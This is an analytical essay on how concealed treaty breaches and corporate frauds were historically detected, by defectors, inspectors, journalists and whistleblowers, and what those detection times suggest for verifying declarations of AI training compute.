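# How concealed regulated activity has been detected, how long it took, and what this implies for underreported AI compute

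## What counts as concealment and as its discovery

Concealed regulated activity is conduct that a rule forbids, limits or requires someone to report, and that the people responsible hide from the body entitled to know about it. States and firms have hidden weapons programmes, emissions, fish catches and financial losses. How these cases were discovered, and how long they went undetected, now matters for artificial intelligence because many proposals for regulating the largest AI systems start from self-reporting. For example, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which anyone who owns or uses thousands of advanced AI chips would declare the chips and what they run on them, and a verifier would check that the declarations are correct and complete. A developer or a state could understate the number of chips or how much it uses them.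 There is very little evidence from AI itself on whether anyone would notice, so most of the evidence has to come from older fields.

Those fields keep records differently, though, so "it took three years to find out" can mean different things depending on who measured the time. Some of what looks like concealment is only privacy or a mistake.

A case counts as concealment only if there was a rule or a duty to report. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, applies a similar condition. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) calls a facility "undeclared" only where the state had an obligation to notify the agency and failed to. Much nuclear activity goes uninspected without meeting that definition. Uranium ore in a mine has not yet reached the stage at which the ordinary inspection procedures begin. A state may fuel submarine reactors with material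 that inspectors don't follow, provided it tells the agency and makes an arrangement first. A few states never took on the duty at all. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) counted five that belonged to no nuclear nonproliferation treaty, so even a secret bomb programme in one of them would break no such treaty.

Similarly, an AI company that won't publish how much computing went into its latest model is being secretive, but there is no breach to detect unless a law (reporting thresholds vary), licence or contract entitles somebody to the figure.

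Concealment also requires an attempt to hide something. Baker and colleagues separate false declarations from ones that are "honest but non-compliant", as when a developer openly reports a deployment that lacked a required approval and hopes the verifier overlooks it. A careful reader of the filing can catch that. Such openness is rare in workplace fraud. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (ACFE, 2026), the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' study of 2,402 frauds that people committed against their own employers, found that only 11% involved no attempt at concealment. The fraudsters created false paper documents in 39% of cases and altered real ones in 33%. Such acts are also the best evidence an outsider gets that a wrong figure was deliberate.

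Without them, honest error is hard to rule out, and it is common. Karpoff (2017), in *Proxies and Databases in Financial Misconduct Research*, examined four databases that scholars use to identify corporate misconduct. Depending on the database, between 2.6% and 42.6% of the events were related to fraud, judging by the charges regulators later brought. An honest error can also become concealment. If a manager notices that a meter reads low but keeps filing its readings, the concealment starts with the first filing after the manager notices.

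### Four dates

Each case needs four dates. Onset is when the concealed breach or the false reporting began. First revelation is when someone outside the concealing group first had specific and credible evidence of it. Public exposure is when the public could learn of it, usually from the press. Confirmation is when an official body established the breach or the concealing party admitted it. The concealment duration runs from onset to first revelation. Time to confirmation also runs from onset, but we keep it separate because it depends heavily on how fast officials and courts act.

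Suppose a factory starts underreporting its emissions in year 0. In year 3 an employee gives the regulator dates and quantities. A newspaper prints the story in year 5, and the regulator fines the company in year 7. The concealment lasted three years, but a researcher working from press archives would count five, and one working from a list of fines would count seven, because each counts to a later event. The seven-year figure is more than double the time the factory kept its secret. It also makes employee reports look like a slow means of detection, although four of those years passed after the employee went to the regulator. For a question about harm, the later dates may matter more, since the factory can go on polluting while the regulator deliberates.

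The concealing group includes everyone who knows about the concealment and keeps quiet, so a worker who has noticed false readings belongs to it until they tell someone outside. In a fraud against an employer, the employer is outside the group, so telling an honest boss counts as first revelation.

The measured time to detection varies as much in real cases as in the factory example, depending on what counts as discovery. *Database Challenges in Financial Misconduct Research* (Karpoff, Koester and colleagues, 2014) describes the case of Computer Associates, an American software company that misreported more than $500 million of revenue from 1998 to 2000. The *New York Times* exposed the misreporting on 29 April 2001, drawing on former employees and industry analysts. The case first appears in the four databases 296, 302, 998 and 1,488 days after the article. The dates differ because two databases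 log corrections to published accounts, one logs shareholder lawsuits, and one logs enforcement releases from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator. If the misreporting began at the start of 1998, the time to detection is a little over three years using the newspaper's date and more than seven using the latest database date.

Across 1,243 cases, Karpoff put the average delay at between 109 and 1,008 days, again depending on the database. In the 2014 working paper, one list of corrected accounts had a median delay of 14 days, but a minority of very late entries raised its mean to 187. The SEC's releases had a median delay of 991 days. A researcher who dates discovery by corrected accounts will therefore usually be roughly right but occasionally far off, and one who uses enforcement releases will typically be off by years.

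Even the newspaper's date is too late to mark first revelation. Karpoff and his co-authors wanted to know when investors learned of the misconduct, which is public exposure. The reporter had the evidence before the article ran, and perhaps someone else had it before the reporter. Often no one recorded that earlier moment, so the date of public exposure has to stand in for it, and the resulting duration is a maximum.

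Some studies use another clock altogether. Black, Nilsson and colleagues (2018), in *Information Production, Misconduct Effort, and the Duration of Financial Misrepresentation*, timed 928 cases of accounting misconduct by the reporting periods that the false statements covered. For Computer Associates that clock would stop in 2000, before the public knew anything. It measures how long a company went on misreporting, which can be shorter than the time it went on hiding the fact. (Both clocks, of course, can time only the concealments that somebody eventually found.)

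Officials seldom get conclusive proof of concealment. The IAEA has found six states in non-compliance with their safeguards agreements: Iraq in 1991, Romania in 1992, North Korea in 1993, Libya in 2004, Iran in 2006 and Syria in 2011. But Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, noted that "non-compliance" had no accepted definition. The agency's glossary, published a few months later, defines it as a state's violation of its safeguards obligations, but the glossary has no legal status. Carlson considers the balance of probabilities the usual standard in international fact-finding. The agency's board can even report a state because inspectors cannot verify that it has *not* diverted nuclear material to weapons. Such a finding may establish that a state did not satisfy inspectors without establishing whether it was building a bomb. Company admissions can be just as partial. A firm that corrects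 its accounts admits that the figures were wrong, but does not necessarily admit that anyone misstated them on purpose. A confirmation date is therefore of little use without a note of what the officials or the company confirmed.

### Evidence and finder

Each case also gets two codes. The detection channel is the kind of evidence that first exposed the concealment, such as testimony, a physical trace, or an account that does not balance. The finder is the person or body that first obtained or recognised that evidence.

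People who study fraud often use a single list for both how it was detected and who detected it. ACFE asks how each fraud first came to light, and its answers include methods, such as document examination and account reconciliation, as well as the people who used them, listed as internal audit, external audit and the police. A fraud that an internal auditor found by reconciling two accounts would fit under two headings. ACFE partly fixes this problem by separately recording who sent in the tips.

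A satellite image of an unreported building is the same physical evidence whether an intelligence agency or a student notices it, but the distinction still matters. If only intelligence agencies can notice such things, everyone else depends on what the agencies choose to share. If students can too, a concealer has far more people to worry about. A few invented cases show how the codes work.

| What happened | Detection channel | Finder |
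|---|---|---|
| A clerk gives a regulator the dates and amounts of false filings | Testimony | Employee |
| An intelligence agency spots an unreported plant in a satellite image | Physical trace | Government |
| A student spots the same plant in a commercial image | Physical trace | Outside researcher |
| An auditor works out that a plant bought far more fuel than its reported output could have used | Account that does not balance | Auditor |
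| A caller says only that someone should test the north drain, and an inspector's sample contains the banned chemical | Physical trace | Inspector |

The last row is a mixed case, which is common. The rule for mixed cases is to code the first specific evidence and then list whatever confirmed it. The anonymous caller helped direct the inspector but supplied nothing that anyone could have acted on alone, so the sample determines the code and the call is recorded as a lead. If the caller had named the chemical, the quantity and the nights on which the factory released it, the code would be testimony, and the sample would be listed as the first confirmation. Nuclear inspectors routinely face this sort of sequence. Baker describes how they look for secret sites partly through tips from national intelligence agencies and then investigate the suspect location. Whether the agency or the inspector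 counts as the finder depends on how much detail the tip contained.

This rule credits only one of the steps that lead to a discovery. Black and colleagues found that accounting misconduct was more likely to end just after a company issued its audited annual statements, particularly when the auditor had added explanatory remarks. They interpret this as evidence that auditors' signals prompt other people to act. If so, when an employee grew suspicious after reading an auditor's remark and went to the SEC, the records would credit the employee and omit the auditor. The statistics can't show who read the remarks, but they are a good reason to record the leads as well as the confirmations.

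### Computing, reported and unreported

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The total is the number of chips, times the operations each one sustains per second, times the seconds they run. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. *AI Chip Sales*, a dataset from the research group Epoch AI, does this by comparing the peak rates at which chips perform 8-bit operations, a fast, low-precision kind of arithmetic. According to Epoch AI, the chipmaker Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the AI processors known as TPUs in the third quarter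 of 2026. Each was worth about 2.5 H100s, for a total of 2 million H100-equivalents. The world's total had already passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

H100-equivalents measure capacity and FLOP measure work done, so someone can report one truthfully and lie about the other. Developers also rent chips from one another and from cloud companies, so the chips a developer owns can differ from the chips it uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* keeps these two quantities separate for that reason. Honest parties can also disagree about how much work was done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run that an operator describes as 10²⁵ FLOP may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵. On the ten thousand chips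 above, the difference is two weeks of running time.

An AI developer or a state can understate its computing in two ways. A known developer can report false figures, for example by omitting a training run or understating its size. Or someone can own chips or a data centre that nobody has declared. In the first case, the verifier knows whom to ask and which building to visit, and can compare the claimed work with what the chips there could have done. In the second, the verifier must first find out that the chips or data centre exist, and so relies mainly on outside evidence such as chip sales, satellite images or informants.

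Some cases fall near the line between false figures and undeclared facilities. An unreported training run in a declared data centre belongs with the false figures, because the authorities already have a record of the site and its chips. It closely resembles what the IAEA calls misuse, such as putting undeclared uranium into an inspected reactor to make plutonium. Unreported AI chips in a building that the authorities know only as office storage belong with the undeclared facilities, because no one has told the verifier that the building holds AI chips.

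Baker found that the IAEA's earlier nuclear safeguards, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. For AI, Baker and colleagues argue that a rational cheat will choose the route least likely to be discovered, so the chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance of detecting it on the route the verifier covers least well.

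## Insiders, defectors and spies

Anyone who hides a weapons programme, an oil discharge or a data centre has to rely on people who know about it. If one of them talks, an outsider can learn things that photographs and financial records would not show, such as what a laboratory is for. Drawing on a career in American intelligence, Hansen (2011) argued in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation* that in many nuclear cases only human sources can get access to the people or buildings needed to establish what is going on.

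Most insiders never expose anything. An insider has to know enough to give specifics, want to speak, reach someone outside who can act, and be believed. Most staff in secret programmes are told very little, so it matters that the three defectors discussed below all had senior posts. Reaching an outsider can be harder than deciding to speak. An employee who notices a colleague's fraud can tell an honest manager, but a scientist in a secret state programme works for the concealer and may have to leave the country. Insiders who speak can also be punished severely. After Mordechai Vanunu gave details of Israel's nuclear programme to the British press, Israeli agents kidnapped him and took him back to Israel, where he spent years in prison, according to ABC 17 News.

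According to Hansen, intelligence officers decide whether to believe a source by checking the account for consistency, looking for a second source and asking about motives. This is harder when another country's service runs the source. A German-run agent known as "Curve Ball" claimed to have conclusive evidence of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. American officials never fully resolved their serious questions about his reliability, but Secretary of State Colin Powell still used his information before the UN Security Council. No such weapons were found after the invasion, which shows that an insider's confident, detailed account is not always a first revelation.

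### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing such weapons, in 1972. In 1973 and 1974 its leadership set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian biotechnology institutes whose main purpose was to hide weapons work. According to *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999), Biopreparat ran 52 sites, and civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of them. Davis estimated that it employed at least 50,000 people at its height, and the Ministry of Defence's own biological facilities perhaps 15,000 more.

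Western governments suspected some of this. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk. According to The Spectator (1993), the CIA blamed weapons research and the Kremlin denied it. By the mid-to-late 1980s British intelligence staff firmly believed that the Soviet Union had a large secret programme. One of them, Christopher Davis, who later wrote *Nuclear blindness*, said in Frontline's interview *Dr. Christopher Davis* that this had not been enough because academics had cast doubt on the claims and governments wanted to be very sure before they openly accused a superpower of breaking a treaty. The analysts had "quite a lot of the bones" but little information about actual weapons. There were also few analysts, because Western governments had closed intelligence desks and cut budgets after the United States gave up its own biological weapons in 1969.

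Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Davis and others debriefed him over several months. He told them the programme was strategic, meaning it included weapons such as plague and smallpox for use against whole populations. In April 1990 the British and American ambassadors protested in Moscow, and in January 1991 a joint team spent two weeks visiting four sites.

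The visits show how testimony can change the way inspectors interpret physical evidence. The Soviet hosts knew the inspectors were coming and had cleaned up. At one site the team found a heavy steel chamber with a badly dented inner door, which they took as a sign of explosive tests. The hosts said that the door had fitted badly and workmen had hammered it. Without Pasechnik's account, the inspectors would have found that explanation harder to dismiss.

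Ken Alibek, then called Kanatjan Alibekov, was first deputy director of Biopreparat and had believed that the Americans were running a secret programme of their own. In Frontline's interview *Dr. Kanatjan Alibekov*, he described touring former American weapons sites in 1991 and finding them abandoned. A general had warned members of the Soviet delegation that they would lose their jobs if they found no evidence of an American programme. Alibek reported that there was none, resigned from the army in January 1992 and defected to the United States later that year. Davis wrote that after this the British and American governments were certain enough the work was continuing that they openly challenged Russia about it as late as 1993.

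The Convention came into force in March 1975, so the treaty breach stayed concealed for about fourteen and a half years, until Pasechnik defected. Counting from the founding of Biopreparat adds a year or two. By January 1993, less than eighteen years after the breach began, Russia's president had admitted the military cause of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, confirming at least that part of the story. That month, *The Spectator* wrote that the British press had never mentioned Pasechnik's name, although he had been in Britain for more than three years.

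Much of the case for Pasechnik's importance comes from Davis, who debriefed him and had argued for years that the programme existed. But Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* also dates the discovery of the programme's full scale to the two defections. Alibek recalled foreign pressure from 1986 or 1987, before either defection, but said it became severe only in 1989. If someone in the West had specific evidence by 1986, the concealment was about three years shorter.

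### Taiwan's plutonium plant

American officials caught Taiwan doing suspicious nuclear research three times in the 1970s, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*. In 1976 they protested about Taiwan's interest in reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used reactor fuel, and the Taiwanese authorities promised to do nothing related to reprocessing again. In early 1977 inspectors noticed suspicious activity at the Institute for Nuclear Energy Research, and Taiwan agreed to redirect its research towards power generation. In 1978 an American team found signs of a secret uranium enrichment programme, and American officials protested again.

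In January 1988 the CIA took Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, a deputy director at the military institute that did Taiwan's nuclear research, out of the country with his family. The Los Angeles Times's *The World* (1988) reported that in March the defence minister announced a warrant for Chang's arrest, and that Taipei newspapers suggested he had taken confidential blueprints. Ten days later the paper relayed a *New York Times* story that Taiwan had stopped building a secret plant capable of producing plutonium and had shut down a reactor. Washington had learned of the plant from Chang. Taiwan's government continued to deny that it planned to make nuclear weapons.

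The earlier discoveries had stopped particular activities but had not ended Taiwan's interest in a bomb. Much of what the inspectors saw in the 1970s was research that could serve either a power or a weapons programme, and a government caught doing it could promise to change direction. A reprocessing plant under construction was much harder to explain, because it would break commitments Taiwan had already made to the United States.

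Chang does not seem to deserve sole credit for ending the programme, though accounts of the case tend to give it to him. *ABC 17 News* reports that by January 1988 the Reagan administration had gathered enough evidence to act, and that it used the death of President Chiang Ching-kuo that month to press his reformist successor, Lee Teng-hui. The same evidence might have achieved less against a president who wanted the bomb and was secure in office.

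Chang told an audience in Taipei that he had feared "ambitious politicians might use nuclear weapons", according to the Taipei Times (2017). By his own account, he did not act for money or revenge. Almost thirty years later, he said in the BBC's *The man who helped prevent a nuclear crisis* that he would do it again.

The dates are less certain than in the Soviet case. Counting from the first breach of the 1976 promise, the concealment lasted at most about eleven and a half years. The plant was still unfinished, so it had probably been concealed for a much shorter time. The *Los Angeles Times* called Chang an "informant", and if Chang had been passing on information before leaving Taiwan, the first revelation came before the defection.

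### The Syrian reactor

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert that Israel believed was a nuclear reactor under construction. According to Bowen, Dover and Goodman's *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, Israel had reportedly found the building by reviewing all its intelligence on nuclear proliferation in the region. It began the review after failing to notice that Libya was buying nuclear equipment from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network.

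Until then, Syria had successfully disguised the reactor. Hansen notes that it sat inside an ordinary-looking shell, with no cooling tower or external cables. The review seems to have succeeded partly because the analysts were now looking for something they had missed. The United States then relied heavily on Israeli intelligence about the site.

It is unclear what kind of evidence came first in Syria. Hansen lists it among cases in which the first sign of a programme was a chance sighting of tell-tale facilities, but according to the headline of a 2009 Associated Press report cited by Bowen and colleagues, the tip came from an Iranian defector. A government therefore made the discovery, but the detection channel could be either a physical trace or testimony. Such uncertainty is common with spies, because an agency that explains how it found one site helps other countries hide theirs. For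 the same reason, human sources probably get less credit in published histories than they deserve, although an agency may also invent a defector to protect a satellite or a wiretap.

Israel told the United States about the reactor before the attack, but the IAEA, which was entitled to know, learned of it later. In April 2008 its director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, complained that neither country had informed the agency in good time. By the time its inspectors reached the site, Syria had removed the signs of a reactor. The agency did not find Syria in non-compliance until 2011, nearly four years after the bombing. A verifier that depends on national intelligence services can thus be among the last to learn of a breach, and little evidence may remain by then.

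### Paying crews to report

A government can do little to encourage defectors like Pasechnik beyond offering them a safe place to go, but it can pay witnesses who are ordinary employees.

Ships' engine rooms produce oily waste water, which crews must filter before discharging it. Filtering takes time and money, so some crews run a pipe around the filter, pump the waste overboard and write a false entry in the oil record book. At sea there may be no witnesses except the crew. But if the ship later enters an American port, the false record book can itself be grounds for prosecution.

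The Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships, the American law on these discharges, gives courts discretion to award up to half of the fine to the person whose information led to the conviction. A $1 million fine could bring a sailor as much as $500,000, which might be many years' pay.

The reward depends on a conviction, so it favours informants who bring evidence, such as a photograph of the pipe, over those who pass on rumours. It also makes buying one sailor's silence less useful to the shipowner, who would have to offer every witness on board more than the court might award. But a large reward gives sailors a motive to exaggerate. Defence lawyers can use that motive to challenge their testimony, so prosecutors need other evidence. A similar reward could in principle go to an AI engineer who reported a hidden training run.

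### The Manhattan Project's leaks

A secret can survive even if it leaks constantly. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had no duty to report itself to anyone, so it is not a case of concealment as defined here, but its leaks are unusually well documented. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Aftergood, 2014) drew on the project's own security history, which the American government had just declassified. That history lists more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached someone who should not have had it, along with about 100 cases of suspected espionage.

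Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the American South preached sermons about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235. Investigators traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless. A Cleveland newspaper published a story on the project, according to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*. The wartime director of censorship still called the project the war's "best-kept single secret".

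One reason is that few people could have explained what the fragments meant. About 130,000 people worked on the project, and according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *media censorship* page, most did not know what they were helping to make. Officials also worked hard to keep the subject out of the press. The security history gave more weight to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front than to the threat of punishment.

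Soviet agents and sympathisers penetrated the Manhattan Project, as Aftergood (2014) points out in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*. Yet in 1944 the project's historians wrote that counterintelligence had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out. Officials had traced hundreds of harmless remarks but missed the important spies. An organisation's belief that it has kept an activity secret is therefore weak evidence that it has done so.

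### A formula for keeping secrets

In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) tried to calculate how long a secret should last, given the number of people who share it. He wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings.

Suppose that each of N people has the same small chance, p, of exposing the secret in a given year, whether on purpose or by accident. The chance that one person keeps quiet for the year is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one fatal leak is then 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as a constant yearly rate, much as a physicist treats radioactive decay, and gets

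L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N))

where L is the probability that the secret has come out within t years. Setting L to one half gives the median time to exposure, which is 0.693 divided by 1 − (1 − p)^N.

To estimate p, Grimes took three exposed secrets and assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. The American surveillance programme PRISM ran for 6 years before Edward Snowden revealed it. Grimes counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as sharing the secret, which gives a p of 4.09 in a million. The Tuskegee study, in which American public health researchers left black men with syphilis untreated, gives nearly the same figure, with 6,700 people and 25 years. The misuse of forensic evidence at the FBI, with 500 people and 6 years, gives 245 in a million. Grimes used the lowest figure to favour the conspirators. The table shows the medians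 for the lowest and highest values of p.

| People who share the secret | Median time, p = 4.09 in a million | Median time, p = 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 170 years | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 17 years | 9 months |
| 100,000 | 2.1 years | 8 months |

For a conspiracy of 1,000 people, the estimated time to exposure is 170 years or about three, depending on which of Grimes's own cases is used to estimate p. Grimes nevertheless concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable". At the lower p, that conclusion depends on a very strict standard, which counts a conspiracy as failed once its chance of exposure passes 5%. A group of 1,000 reaches that point after about twelve and a half years.

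The three cases are also a poor sample. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that all of them came to light. Leaving out the secrets that were kept makes p too high. Grimes acknowledges this but argues that the overestimated headcounts more than make up for it, because spreading one leak over too many people makes p too low. Nobody can count the undiscovered secrets, so there is no way to tell which bias is larger.

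Hagen also questions whether the cases fit the model. The Tuskegee researchers had published their work in medical journals, so it was hardly a secret in the usual sense. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI laboratory, had not taken part in the misconduct and had spent years writing hundreds of letters to superiors, who ignored them. Grimes also measures the time to public exposure rather than to first revelation, and in a case like Pasechnik's the two can be years apart.

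The headcount causes the most trouble in practice. If only 300 people at the National Security Agency really understood PRISM, the chance per informed person would be about 409 in a million, a hundred times Grimes's figure. Either rate is usable if it is applied to the same kind of group it was calculated from. Applying the per-employee rate to the few people who know the whole secret would greatly overestimate how long the secret will last.

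Biopreparat is a rough test of Grimes's formula. With 65,000 people and his preferred p, the formula gives a median time to exposure of about three years and only a 3% chance that the secret would last fourteen and a half years, as it did. The formula would fit better if about 12,000 people knew the secret, less than a fifth of the estimated workforce. That is possible, since some of the 52 sites were workshops and garages, though Davis wrote that many of the staff held clearances that marked them as part of a weapons programme. Soviet citizens also had trouble reaching a foreigner, which would lower p even for those who knew everything, and a single case can't distinguish between these explanations.

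The Manhattan Project is evidence against another of Grimes's assumptions, that a leak from any insider is enough to expose the secret. Even if its 1,500 recorded leaks were spread over three years, that would be one leak per 260 workers per year, nearly a thousand times the rate in Grimes's formula. Almost none of them exposed the project. Grimes's p therefore has to include both the chance that an insider talks and the much smaller chance that a listener understands the leak, believes it and acts on it.

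People also don't leak independently. Wartime patriotism kept a whole workforce quiet at once, and a collapsing government can lead many people to talk in the same year. Suppose a set of secret projects have 10,000 people each. In half of them, loyalty is strong and p is a tenth of Grimes's figure. In the other half, morale is poor and p is ten times his figure. Most of the low-morale projects are exposed within a few years, but after 50 years about 41% of all the projects are still secret, compared with 13% if everyone had Grimes's p. Long-lived secrets are therefore much more common than the formula suggests, and a secret that has already lasted ten years is likely to last longer from that point than a new one would.

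The formula has a technical flaw too. Its yearly rate can never exceed one, so even a million conspirators have a median of at least eight months. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used weeks instead of years and found that a secret shared by 886,640 drug company employees would have an even chance of exposure after 11 weeks. The yearly version gives about 37 weeks for the same people. A real property of secrets would not depend on the calendar. For groups of up to about 10,000 the difference is slight. (In March 2016, Grimes's *Correction* had already fixed a separate error in the treatment of groups that shrink as members die, but it left the formula for a constant group alone.)

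The formula is least useful for small groups. Ross points out in *Can You Keep a Secret?* that no argument from leaks can rule out a small conspiracy that never needs to recruit. If 50 engineers at an AI company knew the true size of a training run, the median time until one of them exposed it would be 57 years or 3,400 years, depending on which of Grimes's values one uses. Counting all the company's employees would give a much shorter time, but most of them would have nothing specific to report.

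## Who detects corporate fraud in large samples, and how soon

Grimes used only three exposed secrets to estimate how often insiders talk. Samples of financial fraud are much larger, because shareholder lawsuits and investigations commissioned by cheated employers leave records that researchers can count. Two studies of such records differ on who exposes frauds and how long they last, mostly because one covers companies that allegedly misled investors and the other covers people who cheated their own employers.

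### Companies that misled investors

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from 2,171 shareholder class actions. American law firms file these suits almost automatically when a share price drops, so a fraud that mattered to investors was unlikely to escape one. The bigger problem was that many suits were baseless. They kept only domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets, which left 501 cases. They then dropped suits that judges had dismissed, suits that settled for less than $3 million, and suits about outsiders such as share underwriters. Finally, they removed 14 cases in which the company apparently could not have known that its optimistic statements were wrong.

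The companies settled all 216 cases before any court ruled on them, almost always without admitting anything, so some cases may have been negligence or honest mistakes. About 43% involved no correction to the company's accounts. The pharmacy chain CVS, for example, allegedly promoted its expansion plans without disclosing that a shortage of pharmacists was holding them back.

To decide who exposed each fraud, Dyck and colleagues read about 800 news articles per case and looked for whoever had set the scandal in motion. This was often someone other than the person the press called the whistleblower. At Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous as the whistleblower. They credited journalists only if the article cited no other source, not even an anonymous employee. As a check, they looked at share prices,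 which fell by an average of 20% in the two days around the chosen articles.

Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, seldom admit to exposing a fraud. Dyck and colleagues therefore credited them with the exposure whenever bets against the company had risen far above normal in the three months before it. This raised the short sellers' total from 5 cases to 22. The rule is generous because some of those traders may only have heard rumours that others started.

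In 64 of the 216 cases, the company's own management or board revealed the problem, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. The table covers the other 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of the 152 | Median length of the alleged fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17% | 17 months |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14% | 14 months |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 14% | 9 months |
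| Journalists | 20 | 13% | 16 months |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13% | 14 months |
| Auditors | 16 | 11% | 20 months |
| SEC | 10 | 7% | 23 months |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 5% | 13 months |
| Shareholders | 5 | 3% | 14 months |
| Law firms | 5 | 3% | 28 months |

The shares vary somewhat between versions of the study. A 2007 working paper with the same title (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007) attributed 19% of detections to employees, 16% to industry regulators, 14% each to journalists and auditors, and 6% to the SEC. That version had 230 cases, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2007). The final article (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) may differ in some details, but it keeps the main conclusion that detection "takes a village".

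The choice of sample matters more than the choice of version. Employees exposed only 12% of cases if the total includes the 64 that companies revealed themselves. In another researcher's sample, drawn from SEC enforcement actions against mostly smaller companies, the company was the source in 71% of cases. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably understates employees' role, because an employee can secretly tip off a reporter.

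Weighting the cases by the size of the fines and settlements raises journalists' share to 24%. Almost all the daily newspaper stories ran in the *Wall Street Journal* or the *New York Times*. Journalists can build a career by exposing a famous company, but they gain little from reporting a technical violation at an obscure one.

Each duration covers the period of misconduct alleged in the lawsuit, so it ends close to public exposure and may miss an earlier first revelation. The SEC and auditors may look slow partly because of the kind of fraud they caught. All of the SEC's cases and 88% of the auditors' involved false accounts, compared with 43% of the analysts'. False accounts may survive several audits, while an over-optimistic announcement about a new product can be proved wrong within months, so analysts would not necessarily have caught the auditors' cases any sooner.

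Industry regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration did surprisingly well at detecting financial fraud, given that it was not their job. They sometimes came across a fraud while using their powers for something else. The SEC, auditors and industry regulators together found just over 35% of the frauds before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and slightly more than half afterwards, according to NBER. The act tightened the rules on company accounts after the Enron scandal.

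In the 2009 version, auditors' share alone rose from 6% to 24% after the act. Employees' share fell from 18% to 13%, although the act had given whistleblowers new protection against dismissal. Dyck and colleagues took this as a sign that the protection had not brought more employees forward, but the five employee cases after the act are weak evidence for that. Most of the fall also results from the rise in auditors' share, since employees' share of the cases that auditors did not find fell only from 20% to 17%.

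### Paying whistleblowers

Employees who expose their employer's fraud usually suffer badly for it. Dyck and colleagues found that 37% of these employees kept their names secret. Of those whose names came out, 82% said that the company had fired them, forced them to quit or significantly changed their responsibilities. Ted Beatty, a trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried to make money from what he knew by betting against the shares and by approaching a short seller, a newspaper, a law firm and the government. He got only a small consulting contract with the law firm. Half of the 16 auditing firms that exposed a client's fraud lost the account within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose clients' frauds were exposed by someone else.

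The False Claims Act, an American law against defrauding the government, offers compensation for this risk. Someone with evidence of such a fraud can sue on the government's behalf and collect 15 to 30% of the money recovered. Healthcare companies get much of their revenue from the government, so their employees can often use the law. Most employees of other companies in the sample could not, because those companies had defrauded investors.

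Dyck and colleagues used this difference to test whether rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. Employees exposed 7 of the 17 healthcare frauds (41%) but only 19 of the other 135 (14%). A gap that large would arise by chance about 1 time in 200. Whistleblowers in the three reward suits that had settled received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, though such suits could take five to ten years.

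Healthcare differs from other industries in ways unrelated to rewards. Its employees may feel a stronger duty to speak up, as people in other closely regulated industries might, or may work closer to the executives who commit fraud. Dyck and colleagues checked for both, and the healthcare effect remained. But 17 cases is a small sample, and the seven healthcare cases do not seem to be seven separate decisions to speak up, because one executive, Donald McLendon, exposed frauds at both Columbia/HCA and Olsten.

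Rewards could also attract false accusations. To test this, Dyck and colleagues compared the share of lawsuits they had discarded as baseless in healthcare (13 of 30) with the share elsewhere (272 of 471). But these were shareholders' lawsuits, so they don't show whether rewards lead employees to make false complaints to the government. Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) studied False Claims Act suits and found that only 30% ended in a settlement, which could mean that many had little merit. Only half of the whistleblowers had raised the matter inside the company first. They were less likely to do so at badly governed companies, which were also less likely to investigate.

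Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, provide better evidence by studying what happened after appeals-court decisions made whistleblowing more lucrative. Employees filed more suits, and the government investigated them for longer and joined a larger share of them. If bigger rewards had mainly attracted hopeless claims, the government would probably have joined a smaller share.

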